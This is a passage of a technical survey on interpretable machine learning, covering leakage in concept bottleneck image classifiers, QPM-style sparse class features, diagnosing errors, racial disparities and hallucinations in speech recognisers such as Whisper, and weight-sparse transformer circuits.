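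A list of concepts can also leave out something the task needs, because designers rarely know in advance which concepts those will be. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of classifying reptiles without the concept "scales". Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, which is enough in principle to tell 200 species apart, but only if each species has a different combination and every photograph shows all eight concepts clearly.

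Later researchers replaced the annotators with language models and CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. A language model lists visual features of each class. CLIP turns the image and each feature's description into lists of numbers, and the dot product of the two lists is that concept's score. For the 200 bird species, a method called LaBo used 10,000 concepts and another, LM4CV, used 32.

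Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared such methods on six data sets covering birds, flowers, food, pets and small everyday images. Their own model was on average 3.45 percentage points less accurate than a linear probe, which applies a weighted sum to CLIP's numbers without using concepts. It trailed prompt learning, which tunes the text that CLIP compares with the image, by 2.44 points. When both models used about one concept per class, it beat LaBo by 6.15 points. All the models used the same small version of CLIP, so the 3.45 points measure the accuracy lost by adding concepts to that network. The model may trail the best image classifiers by much more.

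Part of the improvement came from testing the list on real images. A language-model agent removed concepts that did nothing or duplicated others, and asked for new ones where it could not tell two classes apart. For ten classes of everyday objects, it settled on nine concepts after four rounds. The other change was to score each concept separately for each class by putting the class name into the text, so CLIP compares the image with something like "cardinal, red feathers". These scores are more questionable as explanations, because CLIP can match a photograph to the word "cardinal" whatever words come after it, so a high score may have little to do with red feathers.

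### Why random words work

Jiang and colleagues also tried a bank of 512 random words in place of descriptive concepts, and the classifier was still highly accurate. Simple algebra explains how this can happen. Suppose CLIP described each image with just two numbers, and one image was (3, 1). If the word "spoon" is (1, 1) and "Tuesday" is (1, −1), the scores are

spoon: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4

Tuesday: 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2

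Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the scores contain everything that was in the original numbers. The version of CLIP in these experiments describes an image with 512 numbers, v. If T is the table of numbers for 512 words, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, the scores are s = Tv. A linear probe with weights W then has an exact equivalent that uses the scores:

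Wv = (WT⁻¹)s

Any classifier that the probe can learn can also be written as a set of weights on random words. Every answer would then pass entirely through named "concepts" that explain nothing about the decision. The same is possible with a large bank of sensible names, so high accuracy through a bottleneck is not evidence that the names describe how the model decides.

### Leakage

Concept scores leak when they carry information that the concept names do not describe. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of crows and ravens. Both have black wings, so the true value of "black wing" does not distinguish them. Joint training could still lead g to output 0.90 for every crow and 0.95 for every raven. Both scores round to a correct "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect, yet the score identifies the species with certainty. If a user corrected a crow's score from 0.90 to the true value of 1, the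 answer would change to "raven".

Espinosa Zarlenga defines this case, task leakage, with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(concept score; class) > I(true concept; class)

In the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Inter-concept leakage occurs when one concept's score reveals more about another concept than the first concept's true value would.

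Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage in the standard bird data. They trained classifiers on the original annotations of each photograph, which amounts to giving f perfect concept scores. The best classifier identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, while the published accuracies of widely used concept models exceed 70 per cent. The gap is large even though 37.5 per cent isn't a strict limit, since the annotations contain mistakes and a network may pick up subtle differences that yes-or-no labels omit.

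A majority vote sets the concept labels for each species, so all photographs of a species share the same labels, even if the bird's tail is hidden. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs about 82 per cent of the time. A model that reported only what was visible should therefore match the shared labels about that often, but Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models matched them about 97 per cent of the time. Annotators' mistakes account for some of the difference. The rest suggests that the models were recognising the species and then reporting its typical features.

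To find where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual network with a BagNet, so that each score depended on one small patch. The accuracy of a classifier using the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent, close to what the annotations support, which showed that most of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the picture. Even with small patches, models trained on the shared labels still used the head to score concepts about the body, wings and tail.

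A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. When researchers covered the relevant part of the bird, the model's concept scores hardly changed. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species rather than the beak's shape, then f, which predicts the species from the concepts, learns to treat that score as evidence about the species. A user who intervenes by correcting the score after looking at the beak then can't predict how the correction will affect the predicted species.

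Researchers have proposed several measures of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines scores for both kinds, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well simple classifiers predict the label from true and from predicted concepts. A model can score low on leakage because it has no real bottleneck. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

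### What the remedies cost

Independent training prevents f from learning to exploit g's scores, but its error rate on birds was about four points higher than that of joint training. Rounding every score to yes or no would stop the crow-and-raven trick, but it doesn't stop leakage on CUB, because each species has its own fixed pattern of concept labels. The network can recognise the species first and then output its pattern. Small patches remove more of the leakage, but they also lead to the 29-point fall that Saralajew and colleagues measured.

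Jiang and colleagues' remedy costs much less accuracy. A language model checks whether each concept could apply to each class, and the classifier sets any positive score for an impossible pair to zero. Removing this check changed the results as follows:

| Data set | Accuracy with check | Accuracy without | Interpretability with check | Interpretability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 74.6% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 39.6% |
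| Flowers | 89.5% | 89.6% | 82.4% | 35.6% |
| Pets | 89.6% | 89.9% | 68.9% | 39.5% |

The interpretability score comes from GPT-4-turbo, which answers multiple-choice questions about whether the concepts behind a class are true of it and distinguish it from similar classes. GPT-4o, a related model, did the fact-checking, so some of the gain may come from the two models agreeing with each other. The questions also don't test whether CLIP found the concept in the image. The concepts listed for "cardinal" could all be true of cardinals even if the classifier recognised the bird some other way.

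*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a design that models how concepts depend on one another. One test shuffles the concepts, which should reduce a classifier to guessing if it depends on their meanings. The new design showed no sign of leakage, while Label-free CBM, an earlier model that takes its concepts from a language model, leaked strongly.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues for keeping some leakage, because a model without it can't be accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. The proposed solution is to train the model so that its answers are also right when a person supplies all the concepts. Users can then correct it without losing the accuracy that leakage provides. The drawback is that the visible scores no longer fully explain the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for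 a bottleneck without leakage. It would make more mistakes, but its answers would follow from the visible scores.

### Five unnamed features per class

Other designs limit the number of features instead of naming them. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) represents each class by five features from a shared set of 50. The features are learned without concept labels, and a class's score is the sum of its five features.

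They start by training an ordinary ResNet-50, which has 2,048 final features, with an extra loss that pushes features to respond to different parts of the image. An optimisation program then chooses 50 features and assigns five to each class. It looks for the choice that maximises

(correlation between classes and their features) − (similarity among the chosen features) + (a bonus for features that respond to small areas)

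No two classes may have the same five features, which is easy to satisfy because there are about 2.1 million ways to pick five from 50. Finally, the network trains further with the assignments fixed, so that each feature adapts to the classes that share it.

| Model | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| PIP-Net (prototypes) | 11 to 12 | 82.0% | 86.5% | – |
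| SLDD-Model (2022) | 5 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN (2024) | 5 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM (2025) | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

QPM's accuracy is within two points of the ordinary network's on all three data sets. The two predecessors also use five features per class, but some of their weights are negative or vary in size, which makes classes harder to compare. In QPM, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The researchers therefore correctly predicted that the model would call a Doberman a Rottweiler when its head was out of the picture.

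*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) puts the same kind of final layer on an unchanged DINOv2, a large vision network. The resulting model scored 88.3 per cent on uncropped bird photographs and 94.0 per cent on cars, compared with 87.9 and 91.7 per cent for a linear probe. These results are weaker evidence than they appear that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, because DINO-QPM adds trained layers that the probe lacks, and the probe did worse than in DINOv2's original evaluation, which gave it more of the network's outputs. *CHiQPM* (2025) adds hierarchical explanations, which the model can use to predict a group of related classes when its confidence in a single class is low.

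### Splitting features with MonoQPM

On ImageNet, each of the fifty features serves 100 classes on average, and it would be hard to name anything that 100 classes have in common. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found that QPM's features are often polysemantic. One bird feature, for example, responds to both gulls and sparrows, so a photograph of a gull also raises the scores of sparrows.

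MonoQPM splits each feature of a finished QPM into separate concepts, without retraining the network. For each feature, it takes the training images that the model classified correctly and whose class uses the feature. It records how much of each channel in the earlier layers was active, and compresses this record to one number per image. If the numbers form two clumps, the feature probably combines two concepts. To choose the number of clumps, m, the program fits m bell curves and picks the m with the lowest value of

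(3m − 1) × ln n − 2 × ln L

where n is the number of images and L measures how well the curves fit. With 600 images, an extra curve raises the first term by 3 × ln 600, or about 19, so it has to improve the fit by more than that. Each class then keeps only the concepts that its own images show. A gull photograph no longer adds the feature's full activation to the sparrows' scores.

MonoQPM leaves the top answer unchanged by design, so Norrenbrock and colleagues measured its benefit with prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of possible classes that contains the right one with a guaranteed frequency, and shorter lists are more useful. On ImageNet, with that frequency set at 88 per cent, MonoQPM's lists were 66 per cent as long as QPM's. MonoQPM found an average of 2.58 concepts per feature on birds and 4.93 on ImageNet. When the researchers trained QPM on birds and cars together, it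 used many features for both, and MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in every case.

Another measure, fuzziness, summarises how strongly a model still considers wrong classes at all coverage levels, and lower is better.

| Data set | Ordinary ResNet-50 | QPM | QPM with each feature split in two by class similarity | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.05 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Cars | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
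| ImageNet | 5.49 | 20.46 | 17.03 | 16.45 |

On birds and cars, MonoQPM slightly outperforms the opaque network it came from, but on ImageNet it is about three times as fuzzy. The simple split by class similarity does nearly as well as MonoQPM, and better on cars. Separating gulls from sparrows would shorten the lists even if the two groups were only sets of similar-looking birds, so the gain doesn't establish that MonoQPM found the concepts the network uses. Separating birds from cars is better evidence, though it is an easy case.

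MonoQPM takes a few minutes on the bird data and nearly 12 hours on ImageNet. It works less well on Swin, a vision transformer, where it improved one measure of fuzziness and slightly worsened another. People still have to name the concepts, and the images don't always make the right name clear. For example, MonoQPM split one feature between white water birds and flycatcher-like birds, but the network might have been responding to the eye in both groups.

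## Speech recognition in separate parts and in one network

A concept bottleneck forces a network to base its decision on concepts that people have names for. Speech recognisers once did this without being designed to, because engineers built them as a chain of separate parts that passed speech sounds and words to one another. Single networks have replaced nearly all of these chains and make far fewer errors, but it is much harder to work out which part of a single network caused a mistake.

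### Three parts and one formula

The 2026 paper *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* lists the parts of the classical recogniser as an acoustic model, a pronunciation model and a language model. The acoustic model scores how well a stretch of audio matches each speech sound, or phone. The pronunciation model is mostly a dictionary that spells words in phones, so "cat" is K-AE-T. The language model, usually a table of n-gram counts, gives the probability of a sequence of words regardless of the audio.

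For audio X, the recogniser looks for the word sequence W with the highest probability given X. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

P(W | X) = p(X | W) × P(W) / p(X)

Since p(X) is the same for every candidate, the recogniser only has to maximise p(X | W) × P(W). The acoustic model and the dictionary supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying tiny probabilities, and engineers tune the weight given to the language model's score.

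### Tracing a misheard surname

Suppose someone says "call Doctor Nguyen", pronouncing the surname like "win", and the recogniser writes "call doctor win". An engineer can make the program score the right transcript too and compare the parts. With invented log scores, where higher is better:

| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| call doctor win | −100 | −15 | −115 |
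| call Doctor Nguyen | −130 | −12 | −142 |

The language model already scores the surname higher, so the error must come from the acoustic side, which includes the dictionary. The engineer looks up "Nguyen" and finds that an automatic spelling rule has produced the wrong pronunciation, N-AH-G-UW-Y-EH-N. Adding W-IH-N as a second pronunciation gives the surname the same acoustic score as "win". Its total rises to −112, and the recogniser now gets the name right. The engineer can also check for side effects. "Did we win" is still recognised correctly, because the language model gives "did we Nguyen" a very low score.

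Other faults would have produced different results. If the language score for the right transcript had been −18, the new pronunciation would have raised its total only to −118, and the engineer would also have needed to train the language model on text containing the name. If the right transcript had scored higher than the wrong one from the start, the search program must have discarded it too early. If the dictionary entry had been correct but the acoustic score still poor, the fault would have been in the acoustic model.

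Acoustic models were modular but not transparent. A typical one cut the audio into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and reduced each slice to about 39 numbers. It represented each phone as a short chain of states, called a hidden Markov model, and each state used a mixture of bell curves to score the numbers. A model with 6,000 states and 16 curves per state, where each curve had a mean and a variance for each of the 39 numbers, had about 7.5 million parameters. An engineer could see that a W sound had scored badly but not why, and the usual repair was to collect more recordings and retrain the model.

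### From three parts to one network

The first step away from this design replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network and kept the rest of the chain. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that this cut the word error rate on a test of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. A year later, researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported gains on other material, including a fall from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent on broadcast news and from 52.3 to 47.6 per cent on YouTube videos. The system lost little readability, because the network replaced the one part that nobody could read. An engineer could still trace the surname through the dictionary and the language model.

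In the second step, researchers combined the parts into single networks, trained end to end from audio to written text, with no dictionary. At first these networks made more errors than modular systems. Google's *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) had a word error rate of 14.1 per cent on voice searches, or 10.3 per cent with a language model to re-rank its answers, while the company's modular system had 8.0 per cent. By the end of 2017, another Google team had trained an improved single network on 12,500 hours of speech. Its word error rate on voice searches was 5.6 per cent, against 6.7 per cent for the modular system.

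Modular systems kept their lead for longer where there was less training data. In 2019 researchers at RWTH Aachen University compared the two designs on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings. Their modular system made 15 per cent fewer errors than the single network on the clean test recordings and 40 per cent fewer on the difficult ones. A likely reason is that a dictionary and a separate language model supply knowledge that a single network has to learn from transcribed audio, and this advantage shrinks as the amount of audio grows.

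Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio collected from the internet. One half of the network, the encoder, turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time:

P(W | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, X) × …

Every factor depends on both the audio and the words so far, so there are no separate acoustic and language scores to compare. Whatever the network has learned about how people pronounce and spell "Nguyen" is somewhere in its roughly 1.5 billion weights.

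Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues maintain the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which covered 86 speech recognisers in March 2026. The best average word error rate on short English recordings was then 5.42 per cent, for a model from Cohere, while Whisper large-v3 had 7.44 per cent. By November the best average was about 4.4 per cent, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, with about 2 per cent on read speech and 5 to 12 per cent on spontaneous speech. The best systems of 2005 had error rates of 20 to 30 per cent, according to the same paper. The improvement is clearly large, but these figures don't give its exact rate because the recordings differ.

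Srivastav and colleagues list no classical chain with a pronunciation dictionary among the decoder types for the open models. The leaderboard therefore can't show how far behind a modular system with modern training data would be. The comparisons from 2015 to 2019 are old but remain more informative on that point.

### Higher error rates for Black speakers

The split between sound and language was useful even to people who could not examine the parts separately. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched the recordings for length and the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest rates,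 at 27 and 15 per cent. If a transcript with a word error rate above 50 per cent is useless, the transcripts were useless for 23 per cent of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6 per cent of the white speakers'.

Words missing from the services' vocabularies could not explain the gap. The researchers approximated each service's word list by collecting every word it had produced. Google's list covered 98.7 per cent of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6 per cent of those that white speakers used.

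Another possible cause was grammar. The companies had not published their language models, so the researchers measured perplexity with three public ones. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had an average perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', which means the Black speakers' words were slightly easier to predict. This is surprising, because GPT-2 assigned low probabilities to some features of African American English. For example, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But the Black speakers also used fewer different words, which makes text easier to predict.

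To test the acoustic models, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. A language model gives the correct transcript of a phrase the same score whoever says it, but error rates were still higher for Black speakers, at 13 against 7 per cent for Microsoft and 28 against 12 per cent for Apple. They concluded that the gap came from the acoustic models, probably because too little of the training audio came from Black speakers.

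The test with identical phrases is the best evidence here, since it doesn't rely on GPT-2 resembling the companies' own models. Dialect explains the differences in error rates between sites better than recording equipment does. Recording quality could in principle have affected the test, because all the white speakers were in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, where interviewers at one site had used cassette tape. But the interviews in Washington, DC, were digital and still had a median error rate of 31 per cent, against 15 and 18 per cent at the two Californian sites. In Rochester, New York, where speakers used fewer features of African American English, the median was 20 per cent.

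Finding the faulty part did not make it easy to repair, because there was no dictionary entry to change. The researchers recommended collecting more varied speech. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in home healthcare. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* gives the study's median error rates for one Amazon service as 50 per cent for Black patients and 33 per cent for white patients.

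Researchers can also run the identical-phrase test on a single network, because the test needs only transcripts. It would show that the difference comes from how people sound, but a single network has no separate acoustic model to retrain, and retraining the whole network could also change its spelling and grammar.

### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences that have no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's service in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. Whisper hallucinated on 1.4 per cent of the recordings. In one case, the speaker mentioned only bread and peanut butter, but the transcript added instructions for mixing softened butter in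 a large bowl.

The researchers judged 38 per cent of the invented passages harmful. Some added violence to a harmless story, and others made up names, relationships or illnesses, or sent readers to a website. The rate of invented passages was 1.7 per cent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for the control group. Silence and background noise made up 41 per cent of the length of recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 15 per cent for the control group, and longer gaps made invented text more likely.

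The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers looked for invented text by running each recording through Whisper twice and comparing the results, which would miss any invented sentence that was identical both times. When they re-ran the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text.

Services from five other companies made up no text on those 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured those services because it used only recordings on which Whisper had already failed. It is also out of date, as *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that several recent recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25 per cent or more of a set of noise recordings.

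Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, attributes Whisper's hallucinations to the design of its decoder, a language model that also takes in audio. When the audio carries little information, the decoder still produces likely text, which reflects its training data. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, point out that nobody checked Whisper's training transcripts by hand, so music or silence may have come with arbitrary captions. One of the most common hallucinations is "Thank you for watching."

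Decoders that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) have less of this problem. A CTC network outputs either a piece of text or a blank for each short slice of audio. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) played 8,732 clips of city noise to two recognisers. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97 per cent of the clips, while a CTC recogniser did so for 13.5 per cent. The best CTC model on the March 2026 leaderboard had an average word error rate of 7.40 per cent, two percentage points behind the leader but level with Whisper.

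Published rates for Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things:

| Audio | What counts as invented text | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| City noise (Wang and colleagues) | Any output | 99.97% |
| City noise (Aparin and colleagues) | Output that passes Whisper's own silence check | 96.0% |
| Room noise (Zolkepli) | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
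| Room noise (Zolkepli) | Output containing words | 61.9% |

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports a further figure, 40.3 per cent, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). None of these figures estimates how often Whisper invents text in ordinary use, where most recordings contain speech.

### Word lists and silence filters

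A single network has no dictionary to edit, so users usually correct names by supplying a list of words at run time. Whisper accepts a written prompt for this purpose, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) includes tests of custom word lists in its evaluation of a current recogniser. One common method adds a bonus to the log score of any listed word.

Suppose a network gives "win" a probability of 0.60 after "call doctor" and "Nguyen" 0.05. Their log scores are −0.51 and −3.00, so a bonus of 3 for "Nguyen" gives the surname the higher score. In "did we win", the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.0001, with log scores of −0.02 and −9.21, and the same bonus leaves "win" ahead. A bonus of 10 would produce "did we Nguyen". The method can therefore correct the error, but the engineer doesn't learn whether the network had the pronunciation, the spelling or the context wrong, and has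 to find a safe bonus by trial.

Invented text calls for a different remedy, such as removing silence before transcription. Wang and colleagues note that Silero, a widely used speech detector, was right about only 61 per cent of clips in one collection of environmental sounds, so Whisper would still receive much of the noise. Whisper also has its own check, which discards a passage if the network gives a probability above 0.6 that there is no speech and the average log probability of the written tokens is below −1. Aparin and colleagues found that this check often fails because the network assigns high probabilities to text it invents.

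A third kind of filter deletes commonly hallucinated phrases after transcription. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* introduced a list of them called the Bag of Hallucinations. But people do sometimes say "thank you for watching", so the filter can delete real speech. Zolkepli found that 54 per cent of Whisper large-v3's output for clips without speech exactly matched a phrase on a larger list, but so did roughly 18 to 22 per cent of its output for clips with speech. Such a list is safe to use only when another method has already established that nobody is speaking.

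### Calming three heads, or ninety-six

Wang and colleagues tried to find the source of the invented text inside Whisper. They looked at the decoder's self-attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another. Each of the decoder's 32 layers has 20 of these heads. The researchers switched off one head number at a time and measured how often the model still wrote something when given city noise. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the rate from 99.97 to 24.1 per cent, but also raised the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings from 2.12 to 3.57 per cent.

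They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of noise labelled with empty transcripts. This gave Calm-Whisper:

| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Noise clips with text | Word errors, clean speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
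| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows why it helped to retrain only a small part of the network. Training the whole decoder on noise alone produced a model that no longer transcribed speech.

The three heads that the paper describes as responsible for over 75 per cent of the invented text are really 96 heads out of 640, because each number stands for one head in every decoder layer. Heads in different layers have no special connection just because they share a number, so the paper's description makes the fault sound more local than it was. The heads' effects also aren't additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than switching off head 1 alone, and switching off head 0 along with the three made the results worse. The experiment found a useful place to intervene, but it did not isolate a mechanism.

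Zolkepli's results point to a different part of the model. In 15 matched comparisons, Whisper still produced words for 76 to 91 per cent of real clips without speech when only its attention parts were retrained. Also retraining the feed-forward layers, which contain the model's ordinary neurons, reduced the rate in all 15 comparisons, to between 24 and 81 per cent. The training data and test clips differed from Calm-Whisper's, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

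Zolkepli also showed that silence on noise is a poor measure of success. One existing version of Whisper, trained partly on noise, wrote words for only 16.7 per cent of the room-noise clips, but it also recovered only 41 per cent of short phrases that were really spoken, compared with 70 per cent for the original large-v3. It had become less likely to write anything at all. To address this, Zolkepli collected commonly invented phrases, turned them into speech with a synthesiser and trained on these clips together with the noise. The training data then included clips for which "thank you for watching" was the correct transcript as well as clips for which it was wrong.

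The best model trained this way wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips, compared with 26 for the original, and its recovery of spoken phrases rose to 83 per cent. It still wrote words for 48 per cent of real clips without speech. Its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.31 to 0.40, which a test on English audiobooks would not have shown. Wang and colleagues tested Calm-Whisper's accuracy only on such audiobooks, so its retraining may also have made it less accurate in other languages without their detecting it.

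### Expectations in the encoder

Other researchers have reduced invented text by changing the encoder without any retraining. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper and the speech network HuBERT. They found features for sounds such as laughter and whispering, and more than half of the features reappeared when they repeated the training from a different random start. The later paper on hallucination used these autoencoders to find the features that best predicted invented text, and pushed ten of them in the opposite direction in the encoder's last layer. On city noise, the rate of invented text for large-v3 fell from 96 to 31 per cent, while word errors on clean English rose from 2.11 to 2.38 per cent. Pushing the raw activations instead lowered the rate of invented text only to 90 per cent.

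Recognition of Chinese became much worse, with character errors on one test rising from 9 to 43 per cent. Some of the decline came from the autoencoder, which was not trained on Chinese speech and distorted it even when no features were changed.

Changes to the encoder and to the decoder's attention heads and feed-forward layers therefore all affect invented text. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, looked more directly at whether Whisper's encoder and decoder divide the work as the old acoustic and language models did. They made 700 synthetic recordings in which the speaker says an unexpected word that sounds like an expected one, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit. Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them.

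For each of these mistakes, they disrupted one component at a time by blending its activations with those produced by white noise. Disrupting some part of the encoder restored the spoken word in 85 per cent of cases, and disrupting some part of the decoder did so in 82 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because with so many components tried, some will restore the word by chance. The encoder result suggests that the encoder doesn't deal only with sound, since disrupting it would then be expected to make the transcript less true to the sound. A separate test supports this: using only the encoder's last layer, a simple classifier could distinguish categories of spoken words, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 86 per cent.

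A researcher repeating the 2020 diagnosis on Whisper could not treat the encoder as the acoustic model and the decoder as the language model, because both contain information about which words are likely.

Glazer and colleagues also found that the decoder's activations contain information that distinguishes noise from speech, even while Whisper is writing words for the noise. In layers 10 to 28, simple classifiers trained on these activations separated the two perfectly on a test set drawn from 800 recordings. A monitor could use this information to flag invented passages, which may be more practical than finding their cause.

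Of the faults reported in Whisper, repetition has been traced to the smallest part of the network. The model sometimes writes the same phrase hundreds of times. Changing one attention head in layer 18 of the decoder stopped the repetition in 78 per cent of 102 recordings prone to it. The decoder has 640 heads that connect it to the encoder, so this result is far more specific than Calm-Whisper's.

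### Readable filters for sound

Some designers have made the first step of an audio network readable instead. A network that takes in the raw sound wave begins with filters, each of which is a list of learned weights that slides along the recording. SincNet, which Mirco Ravanelli and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2018, restricts each filter to passing one band of frequencies. Two learned numbers, the lower limit f₁ and the upper limit f₂, determine all of its weights:

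g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

An ordinary first layer with 80 filters of 251 weights each has 20,080 numbers to learn, while a SincNet first layer of the same size has 160. A person can read each SincNet filter as a frequency band, such as 300 to 450 hertz. In Ravanelli and Bengio's experiments on identifying speakers, SincNet made slightly fewer errors than the same network with ordinary filters, so the more readable filters did not reduce accuracy.

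The gain is small, though, because everything after the first layer is as opaque as before. Whisper doesn't need such filters, because its input is a spectrogram, a hand-designed chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. An engineer can read the input to Whisper's first learned layer, but this doesn't help to explain why Whisper invents a sentence.

Readable steps are rarer in the later layers of audio networks. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested one for music. Their network uses seven named qualities, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, to rate the emotions in a piece of film music. When they altered the recordings very slightly to mislead the networks, this one was much more robust than an opaque network of similar design. For speech, the phones of the old dictionary are an obvious candidate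 for such a layer, but forcing a recogniser to pass everything through them would bring back the boundary that end-to-end training removed.

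## Language models with almost all connections removed

A designer can also restrict a network's connections instead of naming its concepts. In an ordinary network, each neuron takes input from thousands of others, so tracing an answer backwards soon involves too many paths to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe language models they trained at OpenAI with almost all the weights set to zero. They expected that such a model would have too few connections to spread one concept over many neurons.

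### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are small transformers (the standard design for language models), trained on Python code that earlier OpenAI models had written. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each position in the list is called a channel, and most of the models have 2,048 channels. Every neuron in an ordinary, or dense, model of that size reads all 2,048 channels, while a neuron in the sparsest models reads only a handful.

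After each training step, the program keeps the values furthest from zero in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. If a table held 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the program kept half of them, the table would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. Later steps can still change a zero weight, which is kept if it grows large enough. The program keeps every weight at first, then reduces the share it keeps over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations in most parts of the network.

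### Twenty tasks and the smallest circuit for each

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In others, it must decide from a file's name whether to open the file for reading or writing, or remember whether a variable is a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The parts it can remove, called nodes, are single neurons, single channels inside the attention layers, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Every node gets a switch, and switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. The program leaves the weights alone and sets the switches to minimise

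task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c is a constant. It then finds the fewest nodes that reach a task loss of 0.15, which means about 86 per cent probability on the right token. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Gao and colleagues measure a model's interpretability by the average number of edges over the 20 tasks, and fewer is better. (They use a geometric mean, so a few huge circuits don't dominate the result.)

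### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening double quotes and another detects opening single quotes. Together they set two channels, one that is positive for either kind of quote and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.

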